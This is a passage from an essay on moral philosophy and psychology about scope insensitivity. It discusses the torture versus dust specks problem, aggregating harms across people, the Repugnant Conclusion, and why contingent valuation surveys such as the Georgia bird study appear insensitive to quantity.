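The evidence that distance explains the difference is mixed. Jay Musen, in an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, found that distance weakened people's sense of obligation. Nagel and Waldmann (2013) attributed the effect to things that usually go with distance, such as how directly a person learns of the need, whether the victim belongs to the same group, and how effective the help would be. Greene replied that some of these are morally irrelevant too. That seems right about group membership, but the effectiveness of the help does matter.

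The Georgia offers have no such obvious anchor, which is why Wei Dai could treat multiplying and dividing as symmetrical corrections.

Kumar and May also warn that a factor can look irrelevant only because someone has described it badly. People who approve of hiring preferences for black applicants but not for white ones may seem to be responding to skin colour, when in fact they are responding to a history of discrimination. The same caution applies to the share of a group that a rescue saves. That share is irrelevant when choosing between patients in two hospitals. But if the group is the last population of a species, or the last speakers of a language, the share indicates whether the group will survive, which someone may reasonably care about.

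### The premise about numbers that is secure

Debunking a flat response requires a claim about numbers that is more certain than the response itself. The modest claim that saving more lives is better, all else being equal, meets this requirement.

Suppose a lifeboat can pick up Ann alone, or both Ann and Ben with no extra difficulty or danger. Picking up both is better for Ben and worse for nobody, so the argument doesn't need to add one person's loss to another's. Even a philosopher who denies that a rescuer must save five people rather than one different person can accept it, because that dispute is about people who compete for the same rescue, and Ann loses nothing when Ben is picked up too. Repeating the step takes us from 2,000 lives to any larger group that includes them. We can therefore see that someone who says saving the larger group is no better is mistaken, without settling any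 dispute between moral theories. This also answers the worry about heuristics, because here we have a right answer to check the shortcut against.

People don't always agree that saving lives counts in favour of an act, even when the number of lives is the same. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested whether people's views about what counts for or against an act are steadier than their verdicts on the act. In one experiment, 204 people read both a switch case and a footbridge case. About 77 percent agreed that preventing five deaths counts in favour of throwing the switch, and just over 60 percent agreed that it counts in favour of pushing the bystander. A fifth agreed in one case and disagreed in the other, which makes little sense because the same five lives are at stake in both. Whether the person acting was "you" or a stranger called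 Abigail made no detectable difference. Andow suggests that the inconsistent participants may have misread the question as asking for an overall verdict. The experiment also didn't ask whether saving five counts for more than saving one. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that everybody finds the premise obvious, although the lifeboat argument doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

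The premise that saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000 is secure partly because it doesn't specify how much better. A household that would pay exactly $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 would not violate it. To conclude that the response should be anywhere near a hundred times as strong, we also need the claim from step 2 that each further life is worth as much as the last. The best support for that claim was the thought that rescuing a child from a river matters no less on a day of many rescues. This is also an intuition, though it is hard to give up and does not come from a feeling that weakens as the numbers grow.

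Together, the two claims justify correcting a weak feeling. A donor who is equally moved by an appeal for 2,000 people and one for 200,000 should not conclude that the two are equally important. If the costs and the chances of success are the same, the donor should choose the appeal that would help more people.

### What the correction leaves alone

None of this counts against refusing to push a man off a footbridge. The numbers in that case are five and one, which anybody can picture, so a failure to register large numbers cannot explain the refusal. Most people refuse to push in the standard experiments, yet most of Andow's participants agreed that saving the five counts in favour of pushing. The samples differ, but at least some of those who refuse seem to have noticed the number and to think that something else outweighs it.

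Königs also points out that an argument from irrelevance works only if a general intuition, such as "distance does not matter", can overrule an intuition about a case. Some philosophers, notably Frances Kamm, give priority to judgments about cases, although Königs notes that even she wants a principle to express a value that is plausible in its own right. But if general intuitions can overrule intuitions about cases, so can the general intuitions that utilitarians reject. One of these is that people have rights which others may not violate for the sake of a larger total. Many find this principle plausible without thinking of any trolley case, and it can remain plausible even when we discover that our reactions to particular trolley cases depend on irrelevant details.

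The same goes for the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death, unless someone holds it only because she can't imagine a billion headaches.

### Shifting confidence between theories

A debunking argument may still matter even if it only makes a moral theory less likely to be true. In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) argue that debunking should lower one's confidence in a view, but never to zero, because later evidence might support the view and the debunking argument might be mistaken. They then ask how someone who is unsure which theory is true should act. One proposal is to score each option under each theory, multiply each score by one's confidence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total.

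In their example, a villain will electrocute two people unless you electrocute one. A deontological theory, which forbids harming one person to protect others, gives 25 points to refusing and 5 to electrocuting the one person. Utilitarianism gives the reverse. The last two columns show the totals for someone who is 70 percent confident in the deontological theory, and for the same person after a debunking argument lowers that confidence to 30 percent.

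| Option | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Total at 70% deontology | Total at 30% deontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocute one | 5 | 25 | 11 | 19 |
| Refuse | 25 | 5 | 19 | 11 |

The change in confidence reverses the choice, though nobody has refuted either theory. This result assumes that the stakes are equal under both theories. If the deontological theory put refusing 60 points ahead instead of 20, a person only 30 percent confident in it should still refuse, since 0.3 × 60 is 18 and 0.7 × 20 is only 14. No psychological experiment can determine the ratio between the stakes. The method also multiplies moral scores by probabilities, so someone who doubts that probabilities should always count in full has reason to doubt the method too.

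Mogensen and MacAskill consider the objection that evolution also explains utilitarianism, which extends a concern for kin and neighbours that natural selection favoured. They reply that debunking weakens rival theories more, because those theories stay closer to the evolved attitudes. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in a common-sense theory, 30 percent in utilitarianism and 10 percent in the view that nothing matters, and that debunking changes these to 20, 15 and 65. The view that nothing matters ranks no option above another, so it does not affect the choice. Utilitarianism's share of the remaining credence rises from a third to about 43 percent, so the common-sense theory would still decide the choice if the stakes were equal.

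How much scope insensitivity should change someone's moral views depends on their reasons for holding them. It gives a strong reason to doubt a theory whose main support is that large and small disasters seem about equally bad. Few moral theories imply that they are, and under most of utilitarianism's rivals, too, saving more people is better when nothing else is at stake. The finding that people offer about the same amount to save very different numbers of birds is therefore weak evidence for utilitarianism over those rivals, because both imply that such insensitivity is a mistake.

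## One terrible harm against very many small ones

Yudkowsky's most disputed example is entirely about weighing one person's loss against other people's, unlike the lifeboat case, where nobody loses anything when the boat picks up Ben as well as Ann. In a 2007 post he asked readers whether they would prefer one person to suffer 50 years of horrible torture, or 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, barely enough to notice. The arrows stand for repeated powers, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it.

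Yudkowsky chooses the torture. He ruled out knock-on effects such as car crashes. In a comment under *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, he explained that he had picked 3^^^3 because it was large enough to make calculation unnecessary. He thinks no natural difference in badness is anywhere near that large, so if the specks add up at all, they outweigh the torture.

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, discusses a more general claim he calls Hangnails for Torture: for any torture session of two years or more, however excruciating, some number of very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, would be worse, other things equal. Many people have a strong intuition that no number of hangnails could be worse than two years of torture.

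The principle that more pains are worse than fewer, other things being equal, shows that 7 billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000. It doesn't show that enough hangnail pains would be worse than torture because, as Pummer points out, those pains differ in intensity as well as number. Somebody can agree that every extra hangnail makes matters worse and still deny that the total ever becomes as bad as torture, just as the sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep rising without reaching 1. This person still takes the number into account, unlike someone who thinks that saving 200,000 lives is no better than saving 2,000.

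### Can anyone grasp the numbers?

Large-number scepticism is the view that intuitions about cases with very large numbers give no evidence, because nobody can grasp such numbers. Pummer sets it out as an argument:

1. We cannot relevantly imagine very large numbers.
2. To have reliable intuitions about Hangnails for Torture, we must relevantly imagine very large numbers.
3. So we cannot have reliable intuitions about Hangnails for Torture.

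"Relevantly" matters here because anyone can calculate how many minutes there are in a billion years. The sceptic means that weighing the pains by intuition requires some feel for their number. A year contains about 525,000 minutes, so enough hangnails to rival the torture might fill billions of years if they came one after another. A person who tries to picture them may picture only a few hundred years' worth. She then registers the whole difference in intensity but only a small part of the difference in number, so the torture seems worse by comparison than it should.

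The philosopher John Broome, whom Pummer quotes, writes that even the best philosophers cannot intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. Jacobsson (2019), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, describes Broome's comparison with building bridges. Everyday intuitions are good enough for laying a plank across a stream, but we set them aside and rely on theory to span a broad river, and Broome thinks we should do the same in ethics when the numbers are large. The comparison is of limited help because engineers can check their theory by whether a bridge stands, whereas a moral theory that ranks enough hangnails as worse than torture has no such test and is supported largely by other intuitions.

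Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, adds that people badly underestimate how quickly small quantities compound. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. Huemer thinks that anyone who says no amount of headache relief is worth a human life is making an extreme version of this mistake. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If one death is worse than any amount of inconvenience, we should presumably lower the national speed limit a lot, because that would save some lives and only inconvenience people, but few people want to do this.

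Huemer mainly challenges the intuition against what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion is that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. This has the same structure as the torture case, with small goods in place of small harms. Huemer thinks our reactions to imagined worlds depend heavily on average well-being and, once the population is large, hardly at all on its size. He accepts the conclusion, and he has an argument for it that does not depend on our ability to imagine large numbers of people. The argument compares three worlds, in which a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

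| World | Inhabitants | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at level 101, and 99 million more at level 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people, all at level 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, because the original million gain a little and the newcomers are glad to be alive. Z seems better than A+, because well-being in Z is higher on average and more equal. If both are true, Z must be better than A. The same reasoning applies to much larger populations with much poorer lives.

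The argument from the three worlds is stronger than the appeal to our poor grasp of numbers. If our intuitions ignore population size whether or not it matters, as Huemer says, then the feeling that A is better than Z is weak evidence about whether size matters. But that doesn't show that Z is better. The three worlds give a reason to think it is, and an opponent has to say which comparison between them is mistaken.

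### Extrapolating from small numbers

Pummer grants that nobody can relevantly imagine billions of years of hangnails, but he asks what we would think if we could. If we have good reason to believe that Hangnails for Torture would still seem false if we had a better imagination, we already have some reason to think it is false, much as we might rely on the report of someone with a better view.

To find out what we would think, he starts with numbers that people can picture. Consider the claim that two years of excruciating torture is worse than X years of minute-long hangnail pains. We can imagine one person having such pains for a year, and sixteen people each having them for a year, which makes sixteen years of pain. Pummer sets X at 4, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and reports that the claim seems just as plausible every time. He then argues as follows:

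1. If some number of hangnails would seem worse than the torture to a person who could imagine any number, we would become less confident in the claim as X grew.
2. We do not become less confident as X grows.
3. So no number of hangnails would seem worse to such a person.

Pummer's sufferers have a year of pains each, while in the original case everyone has just one. He doesn't think this difference matters, because spreading the pains more thinly would make them seem less bad, if anything. He also allows that some people do lose a little confidence as X rises. They may be noticing that the hangnails get worse in total, which doesn't show that they are getting closer to being as bad as the torture.

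His first premise is the problem. If a minute of torture is a billion times as bad as a minute of hangnail pain, and pains add up, then two years of torture is as bad as two billion years of hangnail pain. That is about a quadrillion separate one-minute pains, or more than 100,000 for every person now alive. The torture is 500 million times as bad as 4 years of hangnail pain and still about 16 million times as bad as 128 years. Even someone certain that enough hangnail pain would outweigh the torture would have no reason to be less confident at 128 years than at 4 that the torture is worse.

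| How many times worse torture is, minute for minute | Years of hangnails that equal two years of torture | Multiple of Pummer's 128 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | about 16 |
| 1 million | 2 million | about 16,000 |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | about 16 million |

People are as sure that an elephant weighs more than 128 grains of rice as they are that it weighs more than 4. But a 5-tonne elephant weighs the same as 200 million grains of a fortieth of a gram each. Pummer suggests that a football fan may be able to imagine tens of thousands of people in a stadium, each with a year of hangnails. If torture is a billion times worse than a year of hangnails, 50,000 people are still 20,000 times too few to equal it. So if we stay confident that torture is worse as the number of people grows, that counts against the view that torture is only a few hundred or a few thousand times as bad, but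 hardly at all against the view that the factor is much larger.

Pummer anticipates a rival argument that extrapolates in the other direction. It might seem that 10,000 hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. If so, 20,000 would be worse than two seconds, and at the same rate, about 1.2 million years of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer rejects this argument because once the torture lasts for minutes or hours, many people doubt that any number of hangnails would be worse.

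He has a point, since the numbers at which people lose confidence are not enormous. Five minutes of torture would correspond to 3 million hangnails, or less than six years' worth, so the sceptic cannot easily blame their doubts on a failure of imagination. A defender of adding can reply that five minutes of torture is much worse than 300 separate seconds of it, because terror and despair build up. That would raise the number of hangnails needed but keep it finite.

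Anyone who accepts the starting point, with the 10,000 pains in different people, has agreed that small pains can add up to something worse than a brief extreme one. They then have to explain why this stops being true once the extreme pain reaches some duration between one second and two years. Huemer uses a similar comparison for pleasures. Fifty years of ecstasy may seem better than any amount of mild pleasure, but a single second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. He thinks the judgment about the single second is more reliable because we can grasp the quantities involved.

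Pummer claims only that people who share his intuitions have some reason to reject Hangnails for Torture, and he leaves open how that reason compares with the reasons on the other side. Still, his argument exposes a gap in the sceptic's case. A poor grasp of large numbers might make our intuition untrustworthy, but it is not evidence that a better grasp would reverse it.

### The psychological evidence for scepticism

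Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, argues that the case for distrusting these intuitions is unconvincing. He responds to Broome and Huemer and to more empirical arguments from Joshua Greene and the philosopher Adam Cureton. He considers four bodies of evidence and finds none of them persuasive: scope insensitivity in contingent valuation surveys, people's diminishing sensitivity as the number of lives lost or saved grows, the limits of the brain's basic systems for representing number, and the finding that single victims move people more than groups do.

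The survey evidence seems especially remote from the torture case, since the shoppers in Georgia did not weigh a terrible loss against many trivial ones. If their similar offers for different numbers of birds showed that people cannot make sound judgments about large numbers, the problem would begin at 2,000 birds or fewer, and we would have to distrust many judgments about groups the size of ordinary towns and schools.

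Diminishing sensitivity doesn't explain the intuition either. On the curve R = X × N^b, the response to N victims grows without limit for any b above zero. Someone whose concern followed such a curve would need far more hangnails to match the torture than someone who simply added them up, but some number would still match it. The judgment that no number is enough requires a curve that levels off, or a reason that has nothing to do with sensitivity to numbers.

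People can recognise three or four objects exactly at a glance but can only estimate larger groups. However, this limit on our basic number sense already affects judgments about fifty people, and nobody proposes to discard all of those. The single-victim effect is the most relevant of the four, because the torture has one victim who is easy to picture and the specks have a faceless crowd. But the large replication by Majumder and colleagues did not find the effect, so there may be little to correct for.

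### Do harms to different people add up?

Some philosophers deny that choosing between the torture and the specks is a matter of comparing totals. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin, to give each of the six an equal chance. He thought that when five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great.

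The philosopher Michael Otsuka calls this position scepticism about saving the greater number. The sceptic may accept that we have duties to rescue. She denies only that we must save the larger group when everyone faces an equally serious harm and the rescue requires almost no sacrifice from us. Véronique Munoz-Dardé also questions whether an individual rescuer has any duty that depends directly on numbers, and she distinguishes such a duty from a reason that makes an action intelligible.

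In *Innumerate ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that Taurek had confused what a person experiences with how bad things are. Nobody feels the sum of five people's pains, but it doesn't follow that five pains are no worse than one, because the badness of a harm doesn't depend on whether one person feels all of it. Parfit also distinguished people with something to lose from rescuers with nothing at stake. I may be allowed to save my own life, or my friend's, rather than the lives of five strangers, but an outsider who would lose nothing by saving either group has no such excuse.

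Taurek's thought still appeals to people. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends the utilitarian answer, and one commenter objected that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are separate events that never form one great pain. Parfit's reply works here too. Five deaths are also separate, yet few people conclude that a rescuer should be indifferent between preventing five and preventing one. So the separateness of the sufferers can't be the whole reason for preferring the specks.

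T. M. Scanlon tried to explain, without adding people's claims together, why it matters how many people are affected. On his view, roughly, an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and each person's objection must rest on what the principle does to that person. Suppose a rescuer can save either Carla or both Dan and Eve. Carla's claim balances Dan's. If the rescuer tosses a coin, as she would if Eve were not there, Eve can object that her life has made no difference to the decision. So Eve's claim breaks the tie, and the rescuer should save the two. Critics reply that Eve's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Dan's, so Scanlon seems to be adding claims after all.

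The tie-break doesn't apply when the harms are very unequal, as Scanlon intended. He imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon says we should free him at once, no matter how many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's.

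A reader of *revisiting torture vs dust specks*, a LessWrong post that collected arguments on both sides, gave much the same reason for choosing the specks. She considers each person separately, and thinks that any one of the 3^^^3 who could spare a stranger 50 years of torture by accepting a speck ought to do so. Others asked whether she would also take a penny from everybody who refused to give one to save a starving child. They also pointed out that considering people separately seems to favour torturing 100 people for 49 years over torturing one person for 50. She admitted she had no good answer to this. Refusing to add up harms across people is attractive when the harms differ greatly in severity, but much less so when they are similar.

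### Adding only harms that are close enough

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep two judgments. One is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death. The other is that we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. In the standard version, which Alex Voorhoeve set out in 2014, we add up people's claims to be helped, but only the relevant ones, meaning those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.

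Voorhoeve decides whether a smaller harm is strong enough to count against a greater one by asking whether a person could justifiably avoid the smaller harm themselves rather than save a stranger from the greater one. You may be allowed to save your own legs rather than a stranger's life, but not to let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so even billions of headaches do not count at all against a death. On this view, the dust specks are irrelevant next to the torture, even if there are 3^^^3 of them.

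One problem for this view comes from harms of intermediate size. Suppose that a lost leg is relevant to a death, and a lost finger is relevant to a lost leg but not to a death. With suitable numbers, a rescuer should save 1,000 legs rather than one life, and a million fingers rather than 1,000 legs. But she should save the one life rather than the million fingers. These pairwise choices form a cycle, and the view needs a further rule for when all three options are available. Voorhoeve accepts that adding an option can change which of the others a rescuer should choose.

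Patrick Tomlin and other critics have found further difficulties that arise when equal claims are added to both sides. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person's leg or 1,000 people's fingers, and should save the fingers. Now add a person in danger of death to each side. The fingers are now weighed against a death, which makes them irrelevant, while the leg remains relevant. The rescuer should therefore switch to the side with the leg, although the two additions seem to cancel out. A defender could cancel the two deaths before comparing the other claims, but it's less clear what to do if one added person faces death and the other faces something almost as bad.

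Joe Horton's 2018 objection is about risk, which I'll illustrate with hangnails. Suppose each of a billion people would rather face a one-in-a-billion chance of two years of torture than have a certain hangnail. This seems as reasonable as running a one-in-a-million risk of losing a leg to avoid a headache. If we hold a lottery with exactly one loser, everyone gets the prospect they prefer, and one person is tortured instead of a billion people getting hangnails. A commenter on *revisiting torture vs dust specks* had made a similar argument with a lottery that selects 1,000 of the 3^^^3 people.

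Opponents can reply that we know in advance that somebody will lose the lottery, and that the loser's complaint afterwards is far stronger than anybody's complaint about a hangnail. This reply makes it hard to defend ordinary speed limits, which also accept a few predictable deaths for the convenience of many. But the people in the lottery, like drivers, get the benefit as well as the risk, whereas the victim in Yudkowsky's question may have had no chance of being spared a speck. The argument from risk therefore supports accepting policies with rare terrible outcomes much better than it supports picking out one person to suffer for everybody else.

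### From torture to specks in small steps

The other main argument for adding uses a spectrum of harms, each only slightly milder than the last. It begins with one person who suffers 50 years of torture. Most people would say it is worse for ten people each to suffer something 10 percent less bad. Those ten are then compared with a hundred people whose suffering is 10 percent milder again, and so on. If a speck is a million billion times less bad than the torture, the sequence reaches specks after 328 steps, with 10^328 people, which is still far fewer than 3^^^3. If each stage is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries over from one stage to the next, then the specks are worse than the torture.

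Yudkowsky and Huemer accept every step and the result. Taurek would reject the first step, since he doesn't think ten people's suffering adds up to something worse than one person's slightly greater suffering. Rejecting that step is hard to defend, for the same reason that it is hard to defend preferring the torture of 100 people for 49 years to the torture of one person for 50.

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels accept each comparison but think A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. Huemer replies by supposing that, of four unrelated things, A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Having A and C should then be better than having B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D should also be better than having A and C, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Each pair would be better than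 the other, which is impossible. This argument makes Temkin and Rachels's position hard to maintain. Voorhoeve's circle is easier to defend because it concerns what a rescuer ought to choose, so he need not say that the outcomes themselves are ranked in a circle.

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, finds a different weakness. Temkin assumed that a series of ever milder pains, starting from torture, must eventually get down to a hangnail, but it need not if the steps get smaller. Pains at levels 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 50, never reach 50. So we can accept that for every group of sufferers, some larger group in slightly milder pain is a worse outcome, and still deny that any number of hangnails is worse than the torture.

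A made-up formula shows how this could work. Suppose the badness of n people each suffering a pain of level p is p × (2 − 1/n), and the torture has level 100, so one torture scores 100. Every extra sufferer adds some badness, and for any group there is a larger group with a slightly milder pain that scores higher. But no number of people with a pain at level 50 can score 100, because the multiplier never reaches 2. The formula still ranks all outcomes consistently. If each step makes the pain 10 percent milder, the first comparison holds, because ten people at 90 score 171. The next one fails, because any number of people at 81 scores less than 162.

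Broome is sceptical of intuitions about huge numbers, and he recommends the same scepticism about the spectrum argument. The argument needs some fixed reduction in pain that a larger number of people can always make up for. That is easily confused with the weaker claim that for each case there is some reduction, perhaps a tiny one, that a larger number can make up for, and he doubts that intuition can tell the two apart. He makes his case mainly about populations and the Repugnant Conclusion, where he thinks other philosophers have gone wrong by treating each step as irresistible. Parfit, and later Teruji Thomas, Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, tried to block the conclusion by saying that comparisons between populations are imprecise at some point. Broome argues that a limit of the kind in the formula is enough to block it, even if every comparison is precise.

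The formula keeps the total under its limit by having each extra sufferer add less badness. The second adds half as much as the first, and the tenth adds about a ninetieth as much. One objection is that rescuing a child from a river should not matter less because others have been rescued elsewhere. Huemer raises a version of this objection against theories that give extra lives less value the more people there are. He argues that they make the strength of our reason to have children depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were. Broome says that a limit does not by itself mean that extra people count for less, because that depends on how we assign numbers to value. But he grants that, as the groups grow, each extra person makes up for a smaller and smaller reduction in well-being.

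Someone who prefers the specks can therefore be consistent, but has to accept either a limit on how much small harms can add up to, or a rule that harms below some level of seriousness don't count. Someone who prefers the torture has to accept a conclusion that most people find incredible. One reader of *revisiting torture vs dust specks* could find no fault in the argument from small steps and still preferred the specks. He compared it to a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, which is far more likely to contain a hidden mistake than to show that arithmetic is inconsistent. Another reader answered that we have better grounds for trusting arithmetic than for trusting moral impulses about cases far outside everyday experience. That is fair, but it applies equally to the impulse to agree with each of the 328 steps, most of which involve more people than have ever lived.

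## When an answer that ignores the number can be reasonable

A person who prefers the dust specks to the torture can point to the difference between a speck and fifty years of agony, but the shoppers in Georgia had no such difference to cite, because each drowned bird is the same loss whether 2,000 die or 200,000. Still, offering about $80 for any number of birds may have been a sensible answer to the question as they understood it. Economists and psychologists have proposed several interpretations of such answers, most of which make testable predictions.

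### An attitude in dollars

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people who answer these surveys are expressing an attitude, a liking or disliking of something considered on its own, rather than naming a price. The survey asks for it in dollars. On this account, the strength of the attitude depends on a typical example, such as one exhausted bird with oil in its feathers, and hardly at all on the size of the group.

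If so, questions that mean different things should still rank issues in much the same order. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with 37 public issues, such as the threat of pollution to peregrine falcons, and 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco. Each visitor answered one kind of question: how much they would pay for a remedy, how strongly they would support it politically, how satisfying it would be to contribute, or how important the problem was. The ranking by payment correlated with the other three at 0.76 to 0.84, not much below its own reliability of 0.87. In a later study, 899 adults eligible for jury service judged lawsuits over dangerous products. The ranking of cases by punitive damages correlated with the ranking by outrage at 0.80. Jurors who set damages are not buying anything, so the theory of consumer choice cannot explain why their answers follow a pattern so similar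 to the museum visitors' answers.

The attitude reading also fits what people do when they notice the number. Kahneman and Ritov told people that a population of dolphins, or of some less appealing animal, had declined by a stated percentage. Larger declines drew higher ratings and larger contributions, but the increase was about the same for every species. If participants had multiplied the size of the loss by the appeal of the species, losing an extra tenth of the population would have raised their answers more for dolphins than for an animal they barely liked. They seem instead to have added the size of the loss as one more feature.

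A shopper can reasonably write $80 to mean "this matters a good deal to me" without making any claim about what each bird is worth. But people also neglect quantity where nobody would defend it. For example, they find a painful episode less unpleasant when experimenters add a period of milder pain at the end. The shoppers' answers may be reasonable as expressions of an attitude, but that is no reason to think the answers measure the value of the birds.

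### The satisfaction of giving

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop 2018) describes their telephone survey in the Vancouver area. One group valued a long list of environmental services, from wildlife protection to waste disposal. They then said how much of that sum should go to preparing for disasters, and how much of that to rescue equipment and staff. The other groups started with one of the narrower categories.

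| Good | Group that began with all services | Group that began with disasters | Group that began with rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Preparing for disasters | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People offered about as much for rescue equipment alone as for a whole list of items that included it, but those asked about the whole list first offered only $14 for the equipment. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people get about as much satisfaction from giving to a small good cause as to a large one.

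The economist James Andreoni had used the term "warm glow" more narrowly, for what a donor gains from the act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. Bishop separates the two with a thought experiment. Suppose you give to a fund for grizzly bears, and another donor then withdraws the same amount, so the bears gain nothing. If you are still glad you gave, that gladness is warm glow. He thinks economists should count it because it is a real benefit to the donor. He doubts that, except in extreme circumstances, it would lead people to offer the same amount whatever the number at stake.

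Suppose each household gets a fixed satisfaction worth G dollars from helping birds, and also values every bird saved equally, at v dollars. If it would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, then G + 2,000v = 80 and G + 200,000v = 88, which makes G about $79.92 and v about four thousandths of a cent. This household counts every bird equally, but nearly all of what it would pay is for the satisfaction of helping them.

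Baron's *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (1997) reviews tests of this explanation. If the glow comes from taking part, people should pay more attention to quantity when they only rate how important a problem is, but Kahneman and Ritov found that these ratings were insensitive too. British respondents also neglected quantity when they valued car safety devices, which offer little moral satisfaction. By Baron's account, they offered only 20 percent more for three times the reduction in risk (Kahneman and colleagues put the figure at 29 percent). The question in Georgia concerned higher prices for oil products, which are also an unlikely source of pride.

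Some economists use "warm glow" more loosely, for the good feeling people get from answering a hypothetical question generously, which costs them nothing. Bishop replies that the same anomalies appear in experiments where people buy private goods with real money.

### Contributions, fair shares and budgets

If the shopper thinks of the question as a charity collection, she has no reason to give more to a fund that will save 200,000 birds than to one that will save 2,000, because her $80 would save about as many birds either way. She also has no reason to change her answer if she thinks of her household's fair share of the cost, because all three versions of the questionnaire described the same rule about covering ponds.

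These are among the most reasonable motives proposed, and both are compatible with linear valuation. There is some evidence that people think this way. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994) found in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* that a psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. Baron also reports that people's valuations follow the cost of a good even though they should reflect only its benefit.

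If these motives explain why people ignore quantity, people should attend to it once they understand that their payment won't change the size of the project. Baron and Joshua Greene told participants that the size was fixed, and that the project would go ahead if more than half of them were willing to pay at least their fair share of its cost. Under those rules the sensible answer is whatever the whole project is worth to you. Sensitivity to quantity did not increase. The results of the 11 experiments in Baron and Greene's *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (1996) were generally inconsistent with explanations based on contribution, warm glow, or budgets for certain kinds of goods. They favour a simpler explanation, that the type of good is more prominent in people's minds than the amount.

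Budgets explain why nobody offered $8,000 for 200,000 birds, but not why the average was $88 rather than $160 or $400. If income were the constraint, offers should rise with quantity while the sums are small and level off as they become painful. But offers for safer drinking water stopped at about $15 even for the largest risk, and few households would have trouble paying twice as much. Offers might also be flat because a household keeps a small mental account for wildlife and spends all of it on whichever appeal arrives. But a household that cared how many animals it helped would spend the account on the appeal that helped the most.

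### What people expect the project to achieve

A respondent may offer no more for a larger project because they doubt it would work. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson, who wrote a standard book on contingent valuation, list this doubt among the survey design faults that make people look insensitive to scope. The doubt has to be severe to explain equal offers. If a household values every bird equally and is certain the smaller project would save 2,000, it should offer the same for a project meant to save 200,000 only if it thinks that project has about a 1 percent chance of success. Researchers can ask people how likely they think success is, or describe a more believable plan. The bird survey described the same plan in all three versions, so respondents had little reason to be more doubtful when the number was larger.

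Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, describes a case in which researchers offer one sample a plan to buy a habitat that protects five endangered species, and tell another sample that buying the same habitat will protect two. Respondents in the second sample may reason that the purchase protects all five anyway, and so offer the same amount as the first.

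People may also care more about the survival of a group than about its members. Even 200,000 deaths were only about 2 percent of the migrating birds. Someone who wants ducks to survive but cares little about individual ducks could reasonably see all three figures as the same small threat. But that person should then have offered almost nothing in every version of the survey. If this explanation is right, offers should rise sharply when deaths come close to wiping out the flock, which a survey could test by including such a figure.

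Finally, each shopper saw only one number, which is hard to judge without another to compare it to. Kahneman and colleagues think this is when people ignore quantity completely. If they are right, people who see several amounts should respond to them, which experiments can test by showing options side by side.

### Do better surveys find sensitivity to scope?

Most defenders of contingent valuation blame the surveys, not the respondents. Carson concedes that anyone can design a survey that produces insensitivity, and asks whether careful design, pretesting and interviewing generally prevent it. He argues that critics have exaggerated some of the evidence. Kahneman reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean all the lakes in Ontario than to clean the lakes in one small region. Nobody had published a statistical test, and when Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's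 graph, the offer for all the lakes was 50 percent higher. He counts more than 30 tests that compare independent samples, as the bird survey did. Of 22 studies he reviewed, four found no sensitivity and two gave mixed results.

Kahneman and colleagues reply that a higher offer does not always show that people took account of quantity. In a study by Carson and others, people offered more to restore four species that a pesticide had harmed in Los Angeles Harbor than to restore two. The two were obscure fish, and the four also included the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. Offers would also have risen if people had judged each list by its most appealing animal.

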